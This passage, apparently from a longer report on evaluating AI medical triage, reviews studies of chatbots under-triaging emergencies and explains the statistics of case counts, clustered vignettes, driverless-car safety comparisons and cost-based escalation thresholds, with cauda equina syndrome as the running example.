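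Remarks from friends and relatives, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", affected ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline vignettes. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses to vignettes with such a remark, against 8 of 240 without one. Some of the remarks raised a false alarm, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted, and the researchers found no significant effect where one triage level was clearly right. There is therefore little evidence that ChatGPT Health's sensitivity to irrelevant opinions alone made its advice dangerous. The researchers also found no significant effect of race, but they could not rule out an under-triage rate 14 percentage points higher for Black patients.

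The service ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and Mount Sinai cautions in its announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), that the study covers a single point in time. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that newer models catch 94% to 100% of the same emergencies but raise more false alarms (12% to 28%, compared with about 10%).

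### Did the answer format cause the misses?

The main published criticism comes from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They object that Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt resembled an exam because it required a single-letter answer, restricted the model to the facts in the message and ruled out clarifying questions. To measure the effect, they tested six other models on the same 60 vignettes in four formats. The table gives the results for the four emergency vignettes.

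| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, as in the original test | 17% |
| Original, without the exam instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A single letter | 21% |

Every answer counted as a miss in the 50% advised the patient to be seen the same day, so the figure is weaker confirmation of the original result than it appears. The four-level scale has no option between "now" and "24 to 48 hours", so the two language models that graded the free text recorded same-day advice as the slower option. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers were conditional, for instance telling the patient to go to an emergency department if a home glucose reading was high. A patient who owned a meter and followed that advice could be quite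 safe.

Models do not always score worse when they answer in free text. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, using their own asthma case, three models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they could write freely. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation restores performance. They have since withdrawn that claim as a general rule and now argue only that the format can make results better or worse.

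They also dispute one of the labels. The doctor who audited their results did not agree that the asthma patient, who could speak in full sentences after four doses of an inhaler, had to go to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three doctors agreed almost perfectly with each other on the labels and wrote that no experienced clinician would delay such cases. Nobody can settle this by follow-up because the patient is invented, whereas testers can at least look up what happened to a real patient.

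The criticism weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often the service would mislead its users, but it does not show that the service was safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and the service chose the slower option in 33 responses where "emergency department now" was available. The practical lesson for back pain is to include a same-day level in the scale. Being told to be seen today is very different from being told to be seen within 48 hours for someone with cauda equina syndrome, and a scale that merges the two will either hide real misses or count false ones.

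### The same case put to the model differently

The instructions given with a case can matter as much as the format of the answer. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, tested GPT-5.2 Instant on 80 invented cases, 24 of them with red flags for conditions such as joint infection. They submitted each case three times with the same clinical text, asking once for a reply to the patient, once for advice to a general physician and once for advice to an orthopaedic surgeon.

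| Prompt asks for a reply to | Red-flag cases under-triaged (of 24) |
|---|---|
| The patient | 10 (42%) |
| A general physician | 6 (25%) |
| An orthopaedic surgeon | 3 (12.5%) |

A developer who tested the model with the surgeon's prompt and then released it to patients could underestimate its misses threefold. Part of the gap may be chance, since the researchers ran each prompt only once per case. They scored strictly, counting a reply as a miss if it contained reassurance likely to cause delay, even when it used urgent wording elsewhere. They also changed one clinical detail in each of 20 cases, and in six the advice did not change as it should have.

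In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), GPT-4o mini, an older small model, chose too mild an action in at least 99.7% of its responses to urgent cases. But the prompt told the model to behave as a layperson and not as a clinician, so the test may have measured the model's predictions of how ordinary people would act. The answer form also had separate fields for the action and its timing, and many responses combined self-care with "immediately". The test included only six urgent scenarios. Such a high failure rate is a reason to examine the test's design before drawing conclusions about triage products.

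### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

The broadest comparison of chatbots is in psychiatry, where clinicians have few measurements to rely on and judge urgency largely from what people report, as they do with back pain over the phone. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. A language model wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist checked them all, and 50 clinicians rated them independently.

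The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). With the clinicians' ratings instead of the planned labels, the figure is 35 of 430, or 8.1%. Of all 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. For people who needed an appointment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 20% of the time. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

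The prompt asked each chatbot to state its confidence. Confidence was high in all 23 misses, but it was also high in 95.6% of all ratings, so the ratings carried almost no information about which answers were wrong. In this test, a service that sent only low-confidence cases to a nurse would have caught none of the 23 missed emergencies.

In explaining their misses, the chatbots often described severe deterioration, then justified a slower response because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. Treating a missing warning sign as reassurance in this way resembles the misuse of red flags, since a negative answer to a single red-flag question usually does little to rule out disease.

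These results barely depended on the prompt, unlike those on ChatGPT Health's vignettes. When asked an open question about next steps, with no triage scale, the chatbots still caught 96.2% of the emergencies. However, each vignette was a single message, typically over 500 words long, that contained every fact needed for the right answer, so the test didn't require gathering those facts. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

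Recent models still differ widely on other subjects. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

### Triage turn by turn

A patient names a complaint, and the nurse's understanding of the case changes as the patient answers questions about it. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, imitated this process by showing six language models conversations one part at a time. They used 425 conversations that software had generated from real emergency records and 50 that emergency clinicians had written. At five points in each conversation, the model had to assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a common five-level hospital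 scale on which level 1 means the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment.

They measured agreement with the correct levels using weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large errors more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the completed record. When given the conversation, they scored lower at every point and improved little or not at all with more of it.

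To find out why, the researchers cut and rearranged the conversations. Removing the opening exchange, in which the patient gives the main complaint, changed the models' answers at every later point, while removing later stretches made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the opening exchange to the end, performance recovered once the models reached it. When asked, the models could extract the main complaint and red flags from the later turns, but they did not use them to revise the triage level. In the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on.

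In a final experiment, the models could wait for more information before deciding. Most decided within the first half of the remaining conversation, whereas three emergency clinicians usually waited longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295.

This weakness would matter a great deal for back pain, because patients with cauda equina syndrome often report back or leg pain first and mention numbness or bladder trouble only later, if at all. A model that settles on an urgency level after the first few lines could ask about the groin, receive a worrying answer and leave its advice unchanged. The evidence is limited, because none of the conversations came from real patients and the models read a nurse's questions instead of choosing their own. The plateau remained when the researchers tested the models' built-in reasoning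 mode, but they did not test any commercial triage product.

Heerschap and colleagues tested a much larger sample of 10,030 emergency records and also found that the most urgent patients were the hardest to place. The language-model tool gave 67% of level 1 patients a less urgent level, almost always level 2. The version with written rules did so for 85% of them, and it put 45% of all level 1 patients at level 3 or a less urgent level. Some of the disagreement reflects missing information, because the nurses who set the correct levels could see the patient and the vital signs, which neither tool received. All the patients had been ill enough to be admitted to hospital, and only 43 belonged to the two least urgent levels, so the sample cannot show whether the tools can safely send anyone home.

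### What separates a written case from a patient

In a written case, the writer has already chosen the facts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT Health vignettes are in the first person but include precise details that few patients would offer, such as exact durations and the number of inhaler doses. When a back-pain vignette includes "numb when wiping", its writer has already done the hardest part of the triage, because real patients often leave that symptom out.

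Researchers disagree about whether written cases make automated triage look better or worse than it is in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider written cases a lenient test, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients can also answer follow-up questions, which a one-message test doesn't allow.

A randomised study supports the first view. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the public common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. Some used a language model and the others used their usual sources. Ranji, a hospital doctor, reports in the commentary *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* that the models gave accurate advice when they received the scenarios directly, but were much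 less accurate when people supplied the information. Users typed in incomplete descriptions or misread the reply. The models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term, or gave different answers to similar symptoms.

Even that study was easier than real life in one respect, because the written scenario gave participants facts that a patient would first have to notice. The participants were also not in pain or frightened, and had nothing to lose by choosing wrongly. Fear could make a real patient more likely to seek care, so the net effect on misses is unclear.

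What a test measures also depends on **whether the system has to ask questions**. Ramaswamy and colleagues, and Gökmen and colleagues, instructed the model not to ask any, so a system that would have asked about the bladder got no credit for it. Other tests use simulated patients, which are programs that answer from a record. In part of Heerschap and colleagues' evaluation, the simulated patient could answer the rule-based tool only with yes or no, and it answered no whenever the record did not mention a symptom. Of its answers, 78% were negative, and, as with blanks in clinical notes, some of those may be denials that no patient ever gave. With the other tool, the simulated patient could say that it did not know, but it expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies, far less often than real people do.

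Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing systems in conversations where the patient's answers are scripted in advance. For back pain, the script could open with pain down one leg and reveal the numbness and the slow bladder only if the system asks about them in words a patient would understand. Some of the answers should be "I'm not sure". Testers could report separately how often the system asked and how often it escalated after receiving the answer.

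The last difference is what the user does with the advice. Suppose 100 people with cauda equina syndrome use a chatbot, and the decisive symptom comes up in 60 of the conversations. The chatbot escalates 57 of those 60, and 8 of the other 40 because of other details. Of the 65 people it escalates, 52 go to hospital.

| What the tester measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity on vignettes that always state the symptom | 95% (57 of 60) |
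| Sensitivity in real conversations | 65% (65 of 100) |
| Patients who reach hospital because of the advice | 52% (52 of 100) |

The 13 people who ignore correct advice do not count as misses, because the system escalated them, but they face the same harm as people it misses. A test on written cases cannot detect them, or users who distrust a reassuring reply and go to hospital anyway.

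## How many cases the test needs

Testing on real patients avoids many of the problems with written cases, but evaluators can conclude very little if only a few of those patients have the disease. They can calculate in advance how many patients with the disease they need.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a system misses a share p of the patients who have a serious cause, and a test includes n such patients. The system catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, so it catches all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that misses one in ten would still catch 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. A clean result therefore counts only against miss rates high enough to make it unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest miss rate that the result leaves open is the solution of

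(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has a complication, the true rate could still be about 3%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told surgeons to apply it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, provided the study had more than 30 patients.

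The same equation gives the number of cases a claim requires. To claim a sensitivity of at least 95%, testers need enough cases that a system with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would catch them all less than 5% of the time. It would do so 5.1% of the time with 58 cases and 4.8% of the time with 59, so the test needs 59. A claim of at least 99% requires 299 cases, and a claim of at least 90% requires 29.

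Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. For 59 out of 59, the lower end of that interval is 93.9%, so supporting the 95% claim requires 72 out of 72.

A rule that allows no misses will fail many good systems. A system that truly catches 98% of cases would catch all 59 in a test only 30% of the time. Testers can make the test fairer by adding cases and allowing a miss or two. Each row of the table supports the same claim, that the system catches at least 95% of cases.

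| Cases | Misses allowed | Chance that a 98% system passes | Chance that a 99% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. If a developer sees one miss in the first 59 cases and then decides to collect 34 more, the chance of passing an inadequate system rises above 5%. Repeated attempts also raise that chance. If a developer puts ten versions of a system through separate 59-case tests, and each version's true catch rate is only 95%, the chance that at least one passes is 39%.

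### From cases to patients

The number of consecutive patients to follow is the number of cases needed divided by the base rate. The table uses rates from the military cohort of Rhon and colleagues and the primary-care figures given earlier.

| Condition | Cases per 100,000 | Patients for a 95% claim (59 cases) | Patients for a 99% claim (299 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome, military cohort | 15 | 383,000 | 1.9 million |
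| Cauda equina syndrome, primary care | 80 | 74,000 | 374,000 |
| Spinal infection, military cohort | 9 | 629,000 | 3.2 million |
| Fracture, military cohort | 231 | 25,500 | 129,000 |
| Cancer, primary care | 500 | 11,800 | 59,800 |

These figures are averages, so a sample of 74,000 patients has only about an even chance of containing at least 59 cases of cauda equina syndrome. For a 90% chance, testers should plan for a sample expected to contain about 70 cases, which means 87,500 patients at the higher rate and 455,000 at the lower one.

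Even the military cohort had too few cases to support the 99% claim. It drew on a health system with about 9.5 million members and recorded 187 cases of the syndrome in five years. If a triage system had caught all 187, that result would support a claim of at least 98.4% sensitivity. At the same rate, collecting the 299 cases needed for the 99% claim would take eight years, and few developers will keep a product unchanged for that long.

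Specificity needs far fewer people. With 400 ordinary patients, testers can measure a specificity of 80% to within four percentage points.

### Exact intervals for small samples

Most published tests contain far fewer than 59 cases, so readers need to know how uncertain the results are. The simple formula for a confidence interval works badly here because it gives an interval from 100% to 100% for a system that catches 59 out of 59 cases, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

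The exact method uses the binomial distribution directly. In the Sydney study, clinicians identified 5 of 11 serious cases. The lower limit is 17%, the true sensitivity at which they would find five or more of the 11 only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 77%, the sensitivity at which they would find five or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

| Result from earlier sections | Share | Exact 95% interval |
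|---|---|---|
| Serious cases that Sydney clinicians identified, 5 of 11 | 45% | 17% to 77% |
| Myeloma cases that ChatGPT triaged correctly in Beijing, 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| Fractures that ChatGPT triaged correctly in Beijing, 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Emergency patients with cancer who had a history of cancer, 7 of 7 | 100% | 59% to 100% |

The scores were 100% for fractures and 60% for myeloma, but their intervals nearly touch because each group had only 20 patients. With 100 patients in each group and the same scores, the intervals would be about 96% to 100% and 50% to 70%.

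### What "no misses in 2,500 patients" shows

Suppose a vendor reports that its system assessed 2,500 people with back pain, and that 90 days of follow-up on all of them found no case of cauda equina syndrome among those the system had reassured. At the military rate, 2,500 patients would include about 0.385 cases on average, so the chance that they include none is e^(−0.385), or 68%. A system that reassured everyone would therefore have a 68% chance of the same result.

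| True sensitivity | Chance of no misses, 15 cases per 100,000 | Chance of no misses, 80 cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 14% |
| 50% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% |

At the lower base rate, a system with 90% sensitivity is only 1.4 times as likely to produce a clean record as one that never escalates anybody (96% against 68%), so a clean record is weak evidence of ability. At the higher base rate, the 90% system is about six times as likely to produce one. That is some evidence of ability, but it does not rule out a system that misses half of all cases.

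Applying the rule of three to all 2,500 patients gives an upper limit of 0.12%, or 120 misses per 100,000 users. The base rate is only 15 to 80 cases per 100,000, so even a system that missed every case would fall below this limit. A test with no misses starts to exclude total failure only when it is large enough to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, which takes about 3,700 patients at the higher base rate and 19,500 at the lower one.

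Even in a much larger sample with no errors, the quantity of interest can remain almost unknown. *The First Positive*, a paper on interpreting a positive result from a test that has never given a false one, works through an example with no false positives in 13,000 people. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. A positive result would be right only 1.7% of the time at that limit and always right if the rate were zero.

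### Sixteen versions of one patient

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Tests on written cases usually break that assumption, because researchers run the same vignette many times with small changes. If a system misjudges an asthma attack in a white man, it will probably misjudge the same attack in a Black woman, so the second answer adds little information about how often the system misses emergencies.

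Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of responses per vignette and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike the responses to one vignette are. If ρ is 0, the responses are as varied as if they came from different patients, and D is 1. If ρ is 1, every response to a vignette is the same, and D equals m. Dividing the number of responses by D gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent patients that would be equally informative.

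The ChatGPT Health test recorded 33 misses in 64 emergency responses, but those responses were to variants of only four vignettes.

| Vignette | Misses in 16 variants |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, one version | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, the other version | 0 |

Responses to the same vignette are much more alike than responses overall, and a standard analysis of variance on these counts gives a ρ of about 0.62. The design effect is then 1 + 15 × 0.62, or about 10.3, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as six independent patients. Counting them as 64 patients gives an interval for the miss rate of about 39% to 64%, while counting them as six gives roughly 12% to 91% by the same formula.

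Adding variants would hardly have helped. With ρ at 0.62, four vignettes cannot give an effective sample larger than 4 ÷ 0.62, or about 6.5 patients, however many variants the researchers write. The estimate of ρ is rough because it comes from only four vignettes covering two illnesses. Treating the two asthma vignettes as one cluster and the two ketoacidosis vignettes as another reduces the effective sample to about three.

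Later studies of the same vignettes have the same weakness. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found under-triage in 8 of 48 responses with the original prompt, and all eight came from the asthma vignette without measurements. Their comparisons between formats also pool responses that share a vignette, though they plan to calculate clustered intervals for a later version. Yamin and colleagues, who report that newer models catch 94% to 100% of the emergencies, counted the 64 variants as 64 emergencies and calculated their intervals by resampling "over cases". If a case there means a variant, the intervals are too narrow. A model that caught all 64 would appear to have a miss rate below 4.6%, but if the variants count as only four independent vignettes, the same result shows only that the miss rate is below 53%.

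The psychiatric comparison of 15 chatbots seems to have handled the problem better. Its interval for the emergency miss rate, 1.8% to 15.9%, is about three times as wide as the simple formula gives for 415 independent patients. The extra width would make sense if the interval accounts for all the chatbots having answered the same 28 or so emergency vignettes.

Running a vignette repeatedly, like varying it, is no substitute for adding patients in a test of sensitivity. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 vignettes 20 times through each of their two tools. The tool with written rules assigned the same urgency level on every run, so its 800 answers contain no more information about accuracy than 40 would. The other tool gave its most common answer 85% of the time on average. Repeats do measure consistency, which matters because a real patient gets only one run.

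### Learning more from fewer patients

Few developers can follow 383,000 people. Several methods reduce that number, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

**Pooled registers of confirmed cases** save the most effort. Testers run the records of people known to have had cauda equina syndrome through the system instead of following everyone with back pain. The Scottish count found 149 cases in a year, so a similar register could supply 59 in under five months and 299 in about two years. Cases from the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so the design effect applies again. If the 59 cases came in groups of ten per hospital with a ρ of 0.05, the design effect would be 1.45 and testers would need about 86 cases.

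Testers who sample cases from a register assume that these patients resemble the people who will use the system, and that their records show what they would have told it at first contact. A register leaves out anyone whom doctors never diagnosed. Suppose it covers 80% of cases and the system catches all 59 in the sample. Testers can then claim at least 95% sensitivity for registered cases, but if they know nothing about the rest, they can claim only 0.80 × 95%, or 76%, for all cases.

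**Oversampling high-risk patients** reduces the number of patients a test needs, but it can overstate the system's sensitivity. In the military cohort, cauda equina syndrome affected 56 of the 124,226 patients who started in emergency or urgent care and 131 of the 1,090,378 who started elsewhere. Testers who recruited only in emergency and urgent care would need about 131,000 patients to find 59 cases, a third of the number they would need if they recruited across all settings. However, 70% of the cases started elsewhere. If the system caught 95% of cases in emergency and urgent care and 80% elsewhere, its overall sensitivity would be 84.5%, but the testers would measure 95%.

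Testers could recruit in both places and weight the results. If they took 100,000 patients from each, they would expect about 45 cases from emergency and urgent care and 12 from elsewhere, or 57 in total, compared with 31 among 200,000 patients recruited in the usual proportions. However, the 12 cases would have to represent the 70% of all cases that occur outside emergency and urgent care. After weighting, the 57 would measure overall sensitivity only about as precisely as 23 cases recruited in the usual proportions, which is worse than not oversampling. Even the best division, with about 18% of patients from emergency and urgent care, would be only as precise as 33 cases. Oversampling therefore does not much reduce the number of patients needed unless the system catches the same share of cases in both places. It probably does not, because people with more obvious symptoms are more likely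 to go to an emergency department.

A **paired comparison** tests two systems, or a system and a group of clinicians, on the same patients. This removes the variation that comes from giving each a different set of patients. Heerschap and colleagues compared their two tools on the same 10,030 records and found that one had an under-triage rate 16.7 percentage points lower than the other (interval 15.8 to 17.6). By the simple formula, testing each tool on a separate group would take about 29,000 patients in total to get an interval that narrow.

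With few cases, only the patients on whom the system and the clinicians disagree help show which is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose a system had found 10 of the 11 serious cases in Sydney, including all five that the clinicians found. All five disagreements would favour the system, but five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time. Finding twice as many cases as the clinicians would therefore not meet the usual 5% standard without one more disagreement in the system's favour.

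Paired comparison assumes that the clinicians are a good enough benchmark. A patient whom both the system and the clinicians miss does not affect the result, so a system could match clinicians exactly while both missed half the cases. The comparison also requires a reference standard that does not depend on what the clinicians decided.

**Bayesian analysis** combines the test results with a prior, a statement of which miss rates were plausible before the test. A common type of prior works like a set of imaginary earlier cases. For example, a prior worth 1 miss and 99 catches gives a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 3.0% before any testing. After 20 real cases without a miss, that limit falls to 2.5%. The 20 cases alone would give a limit of 13.9%, so almost all of the precision comes from the prior.

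A prior meant to express ignorance does not avoid the problem. One standard choice counts as one imaginary miss and one imaginary catch, and another counts as half of each. After 20 cases without a miss, they give upper limits of 13.3% and 9.0%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 paper, reports the same difficulty and recommends priors that use all the available information. It also recommends working with the whole range of plausible rates, because a cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions when someone later treats it as the best estimate.

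Suppose System A missed none of 20 cases and System B missed 10 of 200. The rule of three gives A an upper limit of 15%, and B's observed miss rate is 5%, so A looks three times as dangerous if an analyst compares the two figures. But a system with a true miss rate of 5% would miss none of 20 cases 36% of the time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for inviting comparisons between an upper limit and an observed rate, and adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts multiply several such limits together.

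Using a prior assumes that the earlier evidence applies to this system and these patients. That may well be true of results from an earlier version tested on real patients, but not of results from vignettes that always mention the numb groin, because their bias would carry over into the final figure. Reviewers can ask for the limit the prior gives on its own, as in the example above, to see how much the new cases added.

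Near-misses are errors of the same kind that happen to end without the serious outcome, and they are much more common. Emergency scans confirm cauda equina syndrome in only about 5% of suspected cases, so for each confirmed case there are about 20 patients whose symptoms justified a scan. Testers could count how often the system fails to escalate these patients, whatever their scans show. To find 59 such patients, they would need to follow between 3,700 and 19,000 people with back pain, instead of the 74,000 to 383,000 needed to find 59 confirmed cases.

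Testing on suspected cases assumes that a system fails on true cases about as often as on suspected ones. This could easily be wrong, because the suspected cases leave out patients with compressed nerves whose symptoms alarmed nobody. The measure also rewards agreement with clinicians' suspicions. It is most useful for finding bad systems quickly, since a system that often reassures people with a numb groin and bladder trouble is plainly unsafe.

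### The comparison with driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, used the same equation to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Setting p to that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years.

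That figure assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would require observing (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release.

By the same formula, a triage test needs 96 misses. A system that catches 90% of cauda equina cases would miss that many in 960 cases, which would take 1.2 million to 6.2 million patients to find. As with cars, a safer system takes more cases to measure, and one that catches 99% would need ten times as many.

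Fleets have since driven far enough to test the argument. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had logged 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so a record of no deaths would only just count as meaningful evidence. Serious injuries are more common, so they give a clearer answer. Waymo counts 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in a count of three, the reduction would be at least 85%, provided the estimate for human drivers is right.

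Evidence on less severe crashes arrived sooner, as Kalra and Paddock had predicted. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports an 82% reduction in crashes with injuries. These more frequent crashes were a fairly good substitute outcome, because both reductions were in the same direction as the one for serious crashes, though smaller. Triage errors may not follow the same pattern.

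The record does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because they were writing about proof before release, and most of this evidence comes from driverless cars already on public roads. The record also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A test of a triage system on users of one app has a similar limit.

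Triage has an advantage over driving because testers can assemble confirmed cases before release and see how the system handles each one. But a serious crash comes to light at once, whereas a missed patient may reach a hospital weeks later, where nobody knows what the system advised. Comparison with people is also harder. Official statistics give a reasonably good estimate of how often human drivers crash, but the best evidence on how often clinicians miss serious causes of back pain in primary care comes from 11 cases, of which they missed 6.

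Simulators and test tracks can provide evidence before release. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations the researchers had not known about. Such tests can expose a poor system with little driving, but showing that a good system is safe is much harder, because the simulation must include the rare dangers in realistic forms and at realistic rates. Scripted patients have the same limit, since a writer has to decide how often someone with cauda equina syndrome will fail to mention a numb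 groin.

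## Setting the threshold for escalation

A large enough test can show how many ill patients a triage system misses, but not why. The system needs an estimate of each patient's risk and a rule for acting on it, and either can cause a miss. For example, suppose a woman with back pain and a numb groin has a true 3% risk of cauda equina syndrome. One system puts her risk at 0.01% and tells her to rest at home. Another correctly puts it at 3% but escalates only patients above 10%, so it gives her the same advice. The first system needs better questions or better training, while the second needs only a lower threshold.

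Hospital staff can also miss patients whom their own rule would have caught. Hønsi, Dehli and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway*, counted 110 severely injured patients for whom a trauma team should have been waiting. Nobody had called the team for 16 of them, although 10 of those 16 met the national criteria for calling it.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

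The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary escalation. Let R be the number of unnecessary escalations that someone judges to be as bad as one miss. An unnecessary escalation then counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as R units. Let p be the patient's risk of having the condition.

If the system escalates, the patient turns out to be well with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If it reassures, the patient turns out to be ill with probability p, so the expected cost is p × R. Escalating is the better choice whenever pR is greater than 1 − p. The two costs are equal at

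p* = 1 ÷ (1 + R).

| Cost ratio R | Threshold p* | Escalate if the risk is above about |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 ÷ 6 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 1 ÷ 11 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1 ÷ 101 | 1.0% |

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on when doctors should treat. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold is harm ÷ (harm + benefit), where harm is the damage treatment does to a well patient and benefit is the good it does an ill one. The harm counted for a miss in triage is likewise only the harm that escalation would have prevented.

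The threshold is the risk of the least worrying patient the system still escalates, so the average escalated patient has a higher risk. Only about one in 20 emergency scans for suspected cauda equina syndrome confirms it, so doctors accept an average of 19 negative scans per case. For the scanned patients with the least suspicious symptoms, that number must be higher.

Some researchers calculate R from financial costs. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) does this for software that detects atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can lead to a stroke. A false alarm incurs the cost of a confirmatory test and a doctor's review. A miss costs an average of $1,123, which is the 2.5% chance of a stroke multiplied by the $44,929 cost of treating one. If a false alarm cost $100, R would be about 11 and the threshold about 8%. This calculation leaves out the disability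 a stroke causes, so patients would probably want a higher R.

The same calculation for back pain would need the chance that a missed patient suffers lasting harm, and many do not. *Suboptimal prehospital decision-making for referral to alternative levels of care* (Magnusson, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2022) describes 1,312 patients whom Swedish ambulance crews assessed and left at home. About 1% had a condition that needed fast treatment, and reviewers judged that going straight to hospital would have changed the outcome in only five cases. The chance of harm also differs between conditions, so each of the four serious causes of back pain needs its own ratio.

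### What back-pain advice implies

Solving the formula for R gives R = (1 − p) ÷ p, the ratio above which escalation is worthwhile at risk p. The table shows this ratio for Downie and colleagues' estimates and for numbness in the saddle area.

| Patient's answer | Condition | Risk after the answer | Escalate if R is above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged steroid use | Fracture | 33% | 2 |
| Severe trauma | Fracture | 11% | 8 |
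| History of cancer, primary care | Cancer | 7% | 13 |
| Older age, weight loss, or no improvement after a month | Cancer | under 3% | at least 32 |
| Saddle numbness | Cauda equina syndrome | 0.17% | 600 |

Someone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 10 unnecessary escalations should not escalate on a history of cancer alone, but someone who thinks it is as bad as 20 should. The estimated 7% chance of cancer in these patients is uncertain, with an interval from 3% to 16%, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 32.

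The figure for saddle numbness uses the primary-care base rate of 0.08% and Raison and colleagues' likelihood ratio of 2.1. In a service with 100,000 back-pain patients, 80 would have the syndrome, and 22 of those would report numbness. About 13,000 patients without the syndrome would also report it, or 600 for each case found. At the military cohort's base rate of 15 per 100,000, there would be more than 3,000 for each case found.

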